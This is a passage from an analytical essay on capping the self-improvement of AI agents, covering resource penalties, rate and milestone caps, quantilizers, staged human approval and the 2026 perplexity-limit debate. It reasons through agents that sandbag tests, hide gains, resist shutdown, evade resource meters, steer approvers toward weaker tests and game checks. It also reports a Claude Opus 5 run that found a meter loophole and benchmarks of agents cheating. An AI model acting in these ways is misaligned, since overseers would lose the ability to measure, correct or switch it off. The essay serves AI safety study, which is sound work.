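An agent might not pursue what its reward measures even when it has every opportunity to. The AI in Salib's example kept collecting keys it didn't need. Absolute Zero's proposer might have come to value learning, difficult puzzles, or just writing another program in the usual format. Researchers could tell the first two possibilities apart by giving it puzzles that can only be solved by guessing, which are difficult but teach nothing. A proposer that valued learning would stop using them once it could tell that its solver wasn't improving.

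Some of these systems never received a reward for growth. The Darwin Gödel Machine used test scores to choose which programs had descendants, while the language model inside them stayed the same. In *RSI-Env* and Stroganov's experiments, models were instructed to pursue growth. A model might follow that instruction because it has learned to do what people ask. This would also explain why GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after little more than an hour, since a model trying to satisfy a request would stop once the result seemed good enough.

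*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) provides some evidence on how reward-based training affects what models say about power. It tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an openly available reasoning model, on the same 76 scenarios, and checked for reasoning that favoured actions such as avoiding shutdown, hacking, copying itself or deceiving people. Such reasoning appeared 25% of the time after the model had learned from example answers, and 38% after further training on which of two answers people prefer. The rate reached 46% early in the next stage, which rewards correct answers to checkable problems, and fell to 12% by the end of that stage.

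So more training on rewards did not steadily produce more of this reasoning, at least in one small model. The peak is uncertain because two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers there, compared with 88% at the end. None of the scenario types was specifically about acquiring compute or money. Alparslan and colleagues also point out that such answers don't establish that a model has a corresponding goal or would behave the same way elsewhere.

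A low rate can mislead in the other direction too. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models it tested did not fully use their abilities on the tasks they were given. A model that makes only a partial effort has less use for extra resources, but it might seek them if later training made it more persistent.

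## What happens if growth is made expensive or slow?

Researchers limited most of those agents by fixing in advance the machines and money they could use. Designers can also write a limit into the goal itself. A resource penalty subtracts points from the agent's score for each unit of resources it uses, and a rate cap gives no credit for growth above a set amount per period. The agent could still exceed either limit, but it would have less reason to.

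### A price on resources

Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of compute, roughly as it does for language models when methods stay the same. An agent that uses x units and loses λ points for each one scores:

score = a × ln(x) − λx

The number a sets how many points of capability a given increase in compute brings. One more unit adds about a/x points and subtracts λ, so the agent keeps adding units until the two are equal:

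a/x = λ, so x = a/λ

With a = 10 and λ = 0.1, the agent uses 100 units.

| Units used | Capability | Charge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.1 | 5 | 34.1 |
| 100 | 46.1 | 10 | 36.1 |
| 200 | 53.0 | 20 | 33.0 |
| 1,000 | 69.1 | 100 | −30.9 |

If someone gave this agent 1,000 units of compute, it would use only 100, because using more would lower its score. Without the penalty, it would use all 1,000 and look for more. The penalty therefore blocks the collapse argument, at least for compute.

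This works only because returns diminish. If capability rose in proportion to compute, the score would be (a − λ)x. The agent would then use all the compute it could get if a were larger than λ, and none if λ were larger.

A discovery can move the stopping point. If it doubles a, the agent uses 200 units at the same price. To bring usage back to 100 units, the designers would have to double the price, which would lower the agent's best score from 86 to 72. The agent therefore has a reason to hide the discovery or to prevent anyone from changing the price.

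Other discoveries don't change where the agent stops. If a new method makes each unit twice as effective, capability becomes a × ln(2x), which equals a × ln 2 + a × ln(x). The agent gains about 7 points and still uses 100 units. Liu and Gore expect most near-term progress in language models to be of this kind.

Even then, the penalty limits only the size of each project. Suppose the agent has trained itself with 100 units and could train a new version from scratch with better methods. Another run of the same size would again subtract 10 points, and would add 10 × ln(m) if the new methods were m times as efficient. The run gains more points than it loses once m passes about 2.7. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, that takes about 11 months. A patient agent would save points by skipping some of these runs, but one that discounts the future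 might retrain repeatedly, with no limit on its total use of compute.

### What the meter misses

A charge affects only what the designers measure. Csaky's four charges, for example, don't cover the agent's use of people's time or its influence over them. Csaky also mentions that a curious agent may benefit from delegation. The charges would cover the agent's request for help, but they might not cover the computing another system does in response.

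Suppose the agent finds a way to use compute that the meter doesn't record, and the effort this takes lowers its score by only 0.01 points per unit. It now uses 1,000 units instead of 100, and its score rises from 36 to 59. Raising the penalty on recorded compute strengthens the incentive to avoid the meter. If the designers double λ to 0.2, an honest agent halves its use to 50 units, but the benefit of avoiding the meter rises from 23 points to 30. Claude Opus 5 found a loophole of this kind in the *RSIGym* run that Meng and colleagues stopped.

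The designers also have to decide what counts as use. If they charge only for machines that are running, the agent could buy ten data centres and keep nine switched off in case a discovery made them worth using. They could charge for ownership too, but the agent might then sign options to rent the same machines later.

A price on compute also does little to limit the desire for control. An agent that wants exactly 100 units still wants to be sure of getting them. Gaining influence over the electricity company might take very little compute and protect the whole supply. The price makes the agent want less, but it doesn't make the agent more willing to let people switch it off.

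### Penalising changes in ability

Designers could instead penalise power directly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a method called attainable utility preservation. The agent earns reward for a specified task and receives a penalty for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks.

Turner's example is a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise that. Losing the card would make some other tasks harder, so penalising changes in the robot's ability to do other tasks could discourage the kick without anyone having to foresee it. These other tasks can even be random. Turner reports that the method made agents more careful to preserve their options in small grid worlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells evolve by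 simple rules.

The penalty applies to changes in either direction, so a robot would lose points for wrecking a factory or for gaining control of it. This is useful if the robot's job is to carry boxes, but it conflicts with a growth goal, which rewards the agent for becoming able to do more.

Suppose the auxiliary tasks are the same ones that the growth goal counts. If the agent improves by an average of g points and gets worse at nothing, it scores g and loses p × g, where p is the strength of the penalty:

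score = (1 − p) × g

If p is less than 1, the penalty shrinks the score of every such plan by the same proportion, so the agent still prefers the one with the most growth. If p is more than 1, the agent scores highest by not growing at all, so no value of p makes it choose a moderate amount of growth.

Designers could get around this by choosing different auxiliary tasks. They might let an AI translator improve at languages but penalise it for getting better at controlling a bank's computers. That would work if the skills were separate, but a translator that learns to read technical manuals in forty languages has probably also become better at breaking into computers, and better general reasoning would help with both. Turner designed the method for agents with an ordinary task, and does not present it as a reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

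### A cap on the rate

With a rate cap, the agent can use any amount of resources, but only so much of its growth counts. If g_t is its gain in year t and r is the cap, then:

credit in year t = min(g_t, r)

The function "min" returns the smaller of two numbers. With a cap of 10, a gain of 30 counts as 10, a gain of 4 counts as 4, and a loss of 5 counts in full as −5.

The agent can't collect more credit than it has really improved. Each year's credit is at most that year's gain, and the gains telescope to the final level of capability minus the starting level:

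total credit ≤ C_T − C_0

Over T years, the total also can't exceed r × T. An agent can no longer gain credit by forgetting and relearning. If it drops 30 points one year and regains them the next, it earns −30 + 10 = −20.

The same rule makes the agent cautious. Suppose one research project has an even chance of adding 20 points or nothing, and another is sure to add 10. Both add 10 points on average, but under the cap the risky project earns an average of only 5 credits. A temporary setback is even less attractive, since a 30-point fall takes three years of full credit to make up. The agent might refuse to try a new method that would make it less capable for a year and much more capable afterwards.

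Growth above the cap is allowed but wasteful, because the agent can't earn credit later for points it has already gained. If it can choose when to make its gains, it will spread them out. For example, if the yearly cap is below 30 points and the agent finds improvements worth 30 points in the first year, 10 in the second and none after that, it will save some of the first year's improvements for later.

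| Year | Improvement found | Credit if it takes gains at once | Credit if it spreads them out | Gains still in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 40 | |

If the agent spreads its gains over four years, its credit doubles, but it has to keep running through years 3 and 4 to get half of that credit.

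The agent could hold back gains by finishing an improvement without installing it, or by installing it and getting some test questions wrong on purpose. Either way, people who rely on the test would underestimate what the agent could do at short notice. Mittal and Gupta's sealed test wouldn't help, because sealing prevents an agent from inflating its score but not from lowering it.

The cap also applies only to growth that the test measures. Better planning would help the agent survive until year 4. If the test doesn't cover planning, the agent can improve at it as fast as it likes without using up any future credit.

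### Staying switched on

The reserve gives the agent a stronger reason to resist shutdown. Suppose that at the end of each year there is a 10% chance that people will switch the agent off for good, and that the agent doesn't count this as a loss of its existing capability.

| Goal | Expected credit with the risk | Credit without the risk | Benefit of removing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 39 | 40 | 1 |
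| Cap, and gains can't wait | 19 | 20 | 1 |
| Cap, and gains can wait | 34.4 | 40 | 5.6 |

Removing the risk of being switched off is worth more than five times as much to the agent with the cap and a reserve as it is without the cap, because an uncapped agent makes most of its gains before anyone might switch it off.

A cap can also reduce how much an agent would lose by being shut down. Suppose it expects to gain 1,000 points next year and nothing later. With an uncapped goal, it would lose 1,000 points. If the goal counts at most 10 points a year and the agent has 20 years left, it would lose at most 200. So the effect of a cap on resistance to shutdown depends on how much growth the agent expects and how long it could spread that growth out.

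Discounting weakens the incentive to keep a reserve but doesn't remove it. With a discount factor of 0.5, spreading out the 40 points is worth 18.75, compared with 15 for taking them at once. But a large reserve is worth less to an agent that discounts. With a factor of 0.9, a 30-year supply of 10 credits a year is worth 96, and an endless supply is worth only 100. An agent that doesn't discount values the thousandth year of supply as much as the first, so it has a reason both to build a huge reserve and to survive long enough to use it.

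Designers might try crediting the agent for its whole reserve when they switch it off. In the example, the agent would then lose nothing by shutting down after year 2. But if it discounts by a factor of 0.9 per year, 10 credits now and 10 a year later are worth only 19 to it, so it would prefer 20 immediately and would have a reason to get itself switched off. Someone would also have to check how much it had held back.

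### Slow growth can still become enormous

A cap on capability may do little to limit the resources an agent acquires. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points and methods don't improve, an agent that earns its full 10 credits each year needs ten times as much compute every year. If methods improve threefold a year, it still needs about 3.3 times as much. It also has a reason to start acquiring next year's compute now.

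Designers could instead cap the growth of resources, but even a modest-sounding cap of 2.3% a year allows resources to grow about tenfold in a century, a hundredfold in two and a thousandfold in three. The world now uses about 20 trillion watts of power. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 174,000 trillion watts, or 8,700 times as much.

| Growth per year | Years to grow tenfold | Years until today's energy use equals all sunlight reaching Earth |
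|---|---|---|
| 1% | 231 | 912 |
| 2.3% | 101 | 399 |
| 10% | 24 | 95 |

If world energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output after about 1,350 years. Starting small would not delay this much. An AI with a one-gigawatt data centre uses one twenty-thousandth of the world's energy, and at the same growth rate it would reach today's world total in about 435 years.

A cap on the amount added each year is far stricter than a cap on the percentage. An AI that could add only one gigawatt a year would need 174 million years to use as much power as sunlight delivers to Earth.

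Percentages are even less suitable for capability, because most capability scales have no natural zero. Epoch AI's index gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 162, so 2.3% a year would be about 4 points. Adding 1,000 to every score wouldn't change the gaps between models, but the same percentage would then allow 27 points a year.

### Controlled ascent

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) contains an early proposal for tying the pace of an AI's growth to human supervision. It discusses how to build a "Friendly AI", meaning one that benefits people. Yudkowsky was concerned about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human level. With enough computing power and skill at rewriting its own code, an AI could become capable of this before its programmers had finished teaching it to be Friendly. Yudkowsky suggests that they should then ask it to wait while they catch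 up, a temporary delay he calls a "controlled ascent".

For a primitive system, he proposes a counter that goes up each time the system improves itself, for example by adjusting a setting or finding a new rule of thumb. Programmers regularly check the system and approve its changes. If the system normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, it would stop trying to improve itself once 50,000 had built up without approval. If the count still reached 51,000, it would save its state and shut down. The system would check the count after every improvement, since a fast machine could improve itself a great deal in an hour.

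Unlike a rate cap, this allows any speed that the programmers are willing to supervise. They could watch the system make 10,000 improvements an hour and keep approving them, or take two weeks off, during which it would normally make only 14,000.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the counter would miss a takeoff that came from a few very good improvements or finished before the count reached 50,000. A more advanced AI might also notice that something had switched off its self-improvement and regard this as a fault. He therefore thinks such an AI has to accept the pause as one of its own goals.

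Yudkowsky's Friendly AI can stop improving itself because it values self-improvement only as a means to being Friendly in future. If it changes too much without guidance, further changes may make it less Friendly. In his illustration, the desirability of further growth falls from +1,000 to −100 at the first limit and to −10,000 at the second.

An agent that values growth for its own sake lacks this reason. It might pause if it feared that a faulty change would prevent later growth, but it would not care whether the programmers had checked that it was still Friendly. It would also have a reason to cheat the counter, for example by combining fifty changes into one. Yudkowsky expects that a Friendly AI that understands why it needs guidance would instead point out improvements that the programmers had overlooked.

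He intended the delay to be temporary, and writes that a permanent one is "probably impossible to justify" in any reasonable goal system. A rate cap in a growth goal avoids that difficulty in one sense, because the cap is already part of what the agent values and the agent needs no further reason to accept it. But this gives the agent a reason to satisfy the formula without giving it any reason to keep its programmers informed.

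### Limits set from outside

People can also limit growth without adding anything to an AI's goal. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has a threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress. People have to measure a rate of growth to judge when the company has crossed it. Several attempts in 2026 show how difficult this is.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic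 risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR then made its own estimate, with access to internal data from mid-August to late October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how the benchmark results varied with the method. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds what Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

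| Evidence | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same question with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Staff estimates of how much faster they worked | up to 12 times |

METR treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence. Staff had answered with little effort, and a company doesn't necessarily progress 12 times as fast when some of its employees work 12 times as fast. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its lack of detailed questions.

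The benchmark figures have a different weakness. A speed-up compares two rates, so an error in the old rate matters as much as an error in the new one. If a company now gains 20 points a year and seemed to gain 10 before, it appears to have doubled its pace. If it actually gained 14 before, the speed-up is only 1.4. One of METR's explanations for the lower figure across all developers is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities. The benchmarks are also becoming saturated, meaning that models already score close to the maximum.

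Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Even the people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

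The problem is likely to get worse as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, foresaw one reason. Once an AI works on problems nobody has solved, no one knows how difficult they are, so success is harder to score.

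Small gains are hard to measure even in chess, where the rules are clear and every game has a result. Turchin and Denkenberger report that confirming a new version of a chess program is 1% better than the old one takes more than 10,000 games. With no draws, the better program might win by 5,050 games to 4,950. But if the two versions were equally good, the new one would still do at least that well about one time in six. Reducing that chance to roughly one in forty would take around 40,000 games.

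Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many games or test questions. A rate cap is therefore harder to check over shorter periods, which contain smaller gains. To check a daily cap as reliably as an annual one, designers would have to detect gains 1/365 as large, which would take about 133,000 times as many test questions. Under an annual cap, however, an agent could make the whole year's growth in one afternoon and still get full credit.

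## What happens if growth stops at a milestone?

A rate cap slows growth without ever ending it. A milestone cap gives no credit for growth beyond a set level. If an AI translator starts with capability C_0 and finishes with C_T, and the milestone is M, then:

credit = min(C_T, M) − C_0

If the start is 40 and the milestone is 80, the translator earns 30 for finishing at 70 and 40 for finishing at either 80 or 95. A stricter version gives full credit for finishing at 80 or above and none for finishing below. In either version, someone still has to choose which skills the points cover.

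### Never quite certain

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that an agent with the highest possible score could still use an unlimited amount of resources, because it can never be completely sure that it has met its goal. As Gans summarises the argument, an AI asked for a million paperclips can't rule out having fallen short, so it makes more to be safe. The agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep rechecking its count for the same reason.

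With the all-or-nothing milestone, the agent's expected credit is the probability that it has really reached 80. Moving from 99% to 99.9% certainty is worth 0.009 of full credit, so a check that achieves this is worth making if the agent values the resources it uses at less than that. The next step, to 99.99%, is worth 0.0009, and all the checks after 99% are together worth at most 0.01. But an agent with no other goal has no other use for its resources, so it would build a data centre even to raise its expected credit by a billionth.

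A growth agent can also make itself safer by aiming higher. Suppose the test has a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 points, and ten times the compute adds 10 points of capability. If the agent goes by the test alone, a score of exactly 80 leaves it 50% sure that it has reached the milestone. More certainty requires a margin:

| Certainty | Score to aim for | Compute, compared with a score of 80 | Reward added by this step |
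|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.6 | 1.8 times | 0.4 |
| 99% | 84.7 | 2.9 times | 0.09 |
| 99.9% | 86.2 | 4.1 times | 0.009 |
| 99.99% | 87.4 | 5.5 times | 0.0009 |

So the agent grows past the milestone, though not very far if measurement error is its only worry. A wider margin does less to resolve other doubts, such as whether the test questions leaked into its training data, whether someone altered its records, or whether the designers meant something else by "80 points". A smarter agent can think of more such possibilities, and could use any amount of compute to investigate them.

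Having so little to gain also makes the agent cautious about risky plans. If it is 99% sure that it has reached the milestone, a takeover that removed all doubt would raise its expected credit only from 0.99 to 1. If a failed attempt would reduce its credit to zero, it needs a better than 99% chance of success. In the earlier takeover example, an uncapped agent needed an 83% chance, or just over 1% if capability rose in proportion to compute. But an agent with only a 30% chance of reaching the milestone by ordinary means would accept any plan with better odds than that. And a very capable agent might find a way to gain control with almost no risk.

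The agent also has to stay at 80, because its credit depends on its capability at the last step. If being switched off counts as falling below the milestone, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown. Designers could instead give the credit once, when the agent reaches 80, but then it would have no reason to keep its translation skill.

### Settling for good enough

Designers might prefer a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough instead of seeking the most expected credit. With a threshold of 0.99, it would ignore the remaining 0.01 and have no need for endless checks.

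Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer has no reason not to turn itself into a maximiser, which always picks the plan with the highest expected credit. A maximiser does at least as well by the satisficer's own measure, unless others penalise it for being one. So if some plan is good enough, "become a maximiser and let it choose" is normally good enough too. It may also be the easiest plan to find. An agent could take years to work out how to reach 80 points, but if it can edit its own code, it might only have to change the rule for when to stop searching.

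Most agents would have to make a special effort to turn themselves into maximisers, but a growth agent already rewrites itself routinely. The kind of maximiser it becomes depends on whether the designers put the milestone in the goal or in the agent's standard for what is enough. If growth above 80 doesn't count towards the goal, the agent becomes Bostrom's endless checker, which keeps trying to make surer that it has reached 80. If all growth counts and the agent merely accepts 80 as enough, it becomes a maximiser that pursues growth without limit.

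A satisficer may have no reason to avoid rewriting its own decision rule, but that doesn't give it a reason to do so. If it tries familiar plans first and accepts the first one that is good enough, it may never consider the rewrite. Its designers would then be relying on its search order to prevent it, and that order could change whenever the agent improved its planning.

### Thresholds, deadlines and prices

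Designers could put the threshold into the goal, and give the agent full credit once it is 99% confident of having reached the milestone. Further checks would earn it nothing, but a bad result could bring its confidence below 99% and lose it the credit. The agent would therefore avoid a second test that its designers wanted, and might try to stop them from running one. If the goal refers to the agent's own stated confidence, an agent that can rewrite its code could also raise that number directly.

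If the goal has a deadline, so that only the agent's capability on 31 December counts, the agent gains nothing from a check in January or from a data centre that would take two years to become useful. But an approaching deadline can encourage gambling. Suppose the agent has 60 points and time for only one of two projects. The first is sure to add 10 points, and the second has a 10% chance of adding 20. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching 80 points, the first project earns nothing and the second earns 10% of the reward on average. Graded credit, which rewards each point gained, solves this because the first project then earns 10 points and the second an average of only 2.

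After the deadline, the agent has no preferences. It wouldn't resist being switched off in January, but it would also have had no reason to make sure the programs it started in December would stop.

A penalty on effort makes the agent stop at a definite point. Suppose each check subtracts 0.001 of the full reward and cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth. The agent runs the check that raises its confidence from 99% to 99.9%, which is worth 0.009, and skips the next, which is worth 0.0009. But a resource penalty covers only what the designers measure. If the penalty for starting a helper program is 0.0005, and the helper can remove nearly all the remaining doubt, the agent gains by starting it. The helper's own goal may include no penalty on effort, so it could go on checking forever.

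### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes limiting how hard an agent searches for the best action. The designers begin with a set of ordinary actions, such as the research plans that human engineers might propose, and the probability of each. The agent ranks the plans by expected credit, keeps the highest-ranked plans whose probabilities add up to q, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability. With q = 1, it imitates the engineers, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the plans they might propose.

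Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and the one with the highest expected credit is to break into another company's data centre.

| Fraction kept (q) | Plans left | Chance of choosing the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% |

No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the engineers, so the agent's expected harm can't exceed 1/q times theirs, even for kinds of harm nobody anticipated. Penalising specific harms doesn't provide this guarantee. A milestone also makes it easier to keep q large, because many dull plans may reach 80 points and the agent gives up little by choosing any of them.

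The guarantee weakens when the milestone is far beyond what people normally achieve. If only one ordinary plan in a million would reach it, q has to be about one in a million for the agent to have a good chance of succeeding. A harm that the engineers would cause once in a billion attempts could then happen once in a thousand.

Repeated choices also increase the risk. An agent with a 1% chance of choosing a break-in each day has a 63% chance of choosing at least one within 100 days. As a growth agent improves, its designers may also be tempted to update the set of ordinary plans using the plans it now tends to choose. With q = 0.1, three such rounds could make a plan 1,000 times as likely as it was among the engineers.

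### Milestones with human approval

People could also let the agent grow in stages. It would earn credit for reaching 50 points, and the goal would extend to 60 only after people had inspected the agent and approved. Whether the agent cares about approval depends on whether its goal already includes the later stages.

If growth stops at a milestone until someone approves more, each approval gives the agent access to more credit, so it has a reason to influence the approver or the test. It might not need to lie to do this. Suppose an approver thinks the agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and will approve if the chance that it is safe is at least 80%. A perfect test would lead to approval half the time. The agent might instead suggest an easier test, which every safe agent passes and one unsafe agent in four also passes. Then 62.5% of agents pass, and 80% of those are safe, so the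 approver approves every agent that passes. By suggesting this test, an unsafe agent raises its chance of approval from zero to 25%, even though the approver understands the test and reasons correctly.

Current models sometimes pass checks by cheating, even without a growth goal. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark by the AI security startup Gray Swan that measured how often agents do this in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each had 4.1%. Models from several other developers had rates above 10%. Even at 0.8%, an agent would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities, so an approver can't assume that every part of a long test is sound.

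The alternative is to leave later stages out of the goal and write a new goal after each approval. An agent that wants only to reach 50 points gains nothing by passing the inspection, so it has no motive to fool anyone. But it has no reason to welcome the new goal either, and it has some reason to resist it if trying to reach 60 might leave it below 50.

Approvers who rely on the promise of further stages lose influence as the agent becomes more capable. With ten stages worth 10 points each, an agent at the first inspection still has 90 points to earn, which it could lose by misbehaving. At the ninth inspection it has only 10. After the last milestone, when the agent is most capable, the approvers have no more points to offer. The agent no longer needs their approval and has only its existing score to protect and recheck.

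People could avoid this by never naming a last milestone. The agent would always have something to gain from approval, but it would also have a reason to gather resources for all the stages it expected. Its goal would be much like uncapped growth with a requirement to ask permission.

### The dispute over perplexity

AI developers are now discussing staged limits that would bind the developers themselves and would not be part of an AI's goal. These limits still depend on a measure of capability that is hard to manipulate.

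In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it wasn't trained on. If the model typically gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that appears in scaling laws. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for predicting its own code. The last two columns of the table below convert them, assuming natural logarithms.

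| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit they won't cross until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is finding a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

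On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took this further in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing evolving limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. They suggested perplexity as a measure. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, but developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

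Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 scaling-laws paper, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One is that loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

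IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Scores also rose across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, from 130 to 133 to 140, though their loss was almost the same.

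Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses the gains from reasoning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A perplexity limit would therefore have done little to slow OpenAI's progress over that period.

The other two drawbacks concern how developers would respond. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. A limit on pretraining would also lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

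Some of Anthropic's test results fit Kaplan's view that larger pretrained models are not themselves the main problem. IT之家 reports that the larger Fable 5.2 had a lower automated misalignment score than Haiku 5.5 (2.67 compared with 3.19). But Kaplan warns that models have become more aware of being tested, which makes such scores harder to interpret. Claude Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when asked to, which supports Pachocki's call for a new way to monitor models.

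Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each need 100 bits to encode the same passage. If one divides it into 50 tokens and the other into 40, they use 2 and 2.5 bits per token, which gives perplexities of 4 and 5.7. Only the first is below a limit of 5, even though both models predict the passage equally well.

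Nobody knows what loss a perfect predictor would reach. If it were 0.6, going from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable loss, and going from 0.7 to 0.65 would remove half of the rest. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach this minimum. If he is right, limits set at equal intervals of loss would allow a larger leap at each stage than at the one before.

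A limit on training compute would have its own gaps. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train. The curve Anthropic published also includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, so a limit that applied only at public release would have missed it.

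Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. IT之家 reports that he also proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies and requiring a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successor.

None of this would change what an AI wants. If a company stopped at a loss of 0.70, an AI with a growth goal would still gain from any improvement that perplexity doesn't measure. It would also have an incentive to make its loss look worse than it could be, for the same reason as a company trying to evade the limit.

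## Do the limits keep what growth was wanted for?

A limit on growth can make an agent less troublesome but still defeat the purpose for which its designers wanted growth. The table shows how each limit affects the four purposes.

| Purpose | Price on resources | Rate cap | Milestone cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without a teacher | Survives | Survives, but slower | Ends at the milestone |
| Avoiding a brittle fixed target | Survives, though someone has to adjust the prices | Survives if all learning counts | Lost |
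| Science and understanding | Favours cheap discoveries | Favours safe projects and secrecy | Ends at the milestone |
| Enlarging what people can do | Leaves people more resources | Leaves people more time | Keeps the AI closer to people's level |

Of the limits, a milestone loses the most of what growth was wanted for. Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment so that designers wouldn't have to write a new goal for every task, and "reach 80 points" is that kind of goal. Suppose the AI translator reaches 80 and then gets a customer whose language the test doesn't cover. An agent with an open-ended learning goal would start learning the language. The capped translator gains nothing by learning it, so someone has to decide what it should learn next and write another milestone.

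A penalty leaves the agent free to choose what to learn, but it treats all learning alike. Suppose an agent would earn 5 points for reanalysing old data, minus a penalty of 1, and 50 points for building a new telescope, minus a penalty of 60. It won't build the telescope, even if astronomers would gladly pay for it. Looks's idea of weighting progress by subject would help if astronomy got enough weight.

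A rate cap makes an agent a poor scientist, because the agent avoids risky projects and keeps finished results in reserve, where other scientists can't build on them.

None of these limits mentions people. An AI that used little electricity, improved slowly, stopped at 80 points and never helped anyone would comply with all of them.

### The hope that a curious AI would keep people

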